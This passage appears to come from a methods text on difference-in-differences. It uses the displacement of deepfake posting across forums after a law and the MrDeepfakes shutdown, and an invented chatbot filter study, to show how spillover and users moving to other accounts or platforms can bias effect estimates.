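Website B has this measurement problem because its users choose their own tags. The researchers could not rule out that some users had simply stopped using the "Celebrities" or "Fakes" tags. The "AI-generated" tag was also fairly new, so it may have been growing in a way that no mix of older categories could reproduce.

The researchers conclude that activity mainly moved from one platform to another, but they did not follow individual users between sites, so they could not observe this directly. The numbers also suggest that displaced posters account for only part of the increase. Over 23 weeks, Website A gained about 2,600 more newly active contributors than predicted, although a few people may be counted twice, while MrDeepfakes had only 1,880 contributors in its entire history. Former viewers may have started posting, or interest in these images may have been growing anyway.

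The results suggest that the law and the shutdown did not quickly reduce this material on the three forums. They also show why such forums would make a poor comparison group for a study of MrDeepfakes itself. If its users moved there, difference-in-differences would count the displaced posts twice, as it would with Grok's standalone app.

The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in the invented study. The filter appears to prevent 480,000 harmful requests a month across the 120,000 treated accounts. If users made a tenth of those requests through friends' accounts in comparison countries, each comparison account would gain about 0.17 requests, and the estimate would overstate the effect by roughly that amount. The analyst could check for this by excluding comparison countries that share a language with a treated country. If the estimate then moves toward zero, interference is a likely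 reason.

If the users opened new accounts instead, the estimate for the original accounts would be correct, but it would exaggerate the fall in harmful requests across the platform. Counting requests from new accounts would reveal this. Requests that moved to another company's chatbot would not appear in the logs.
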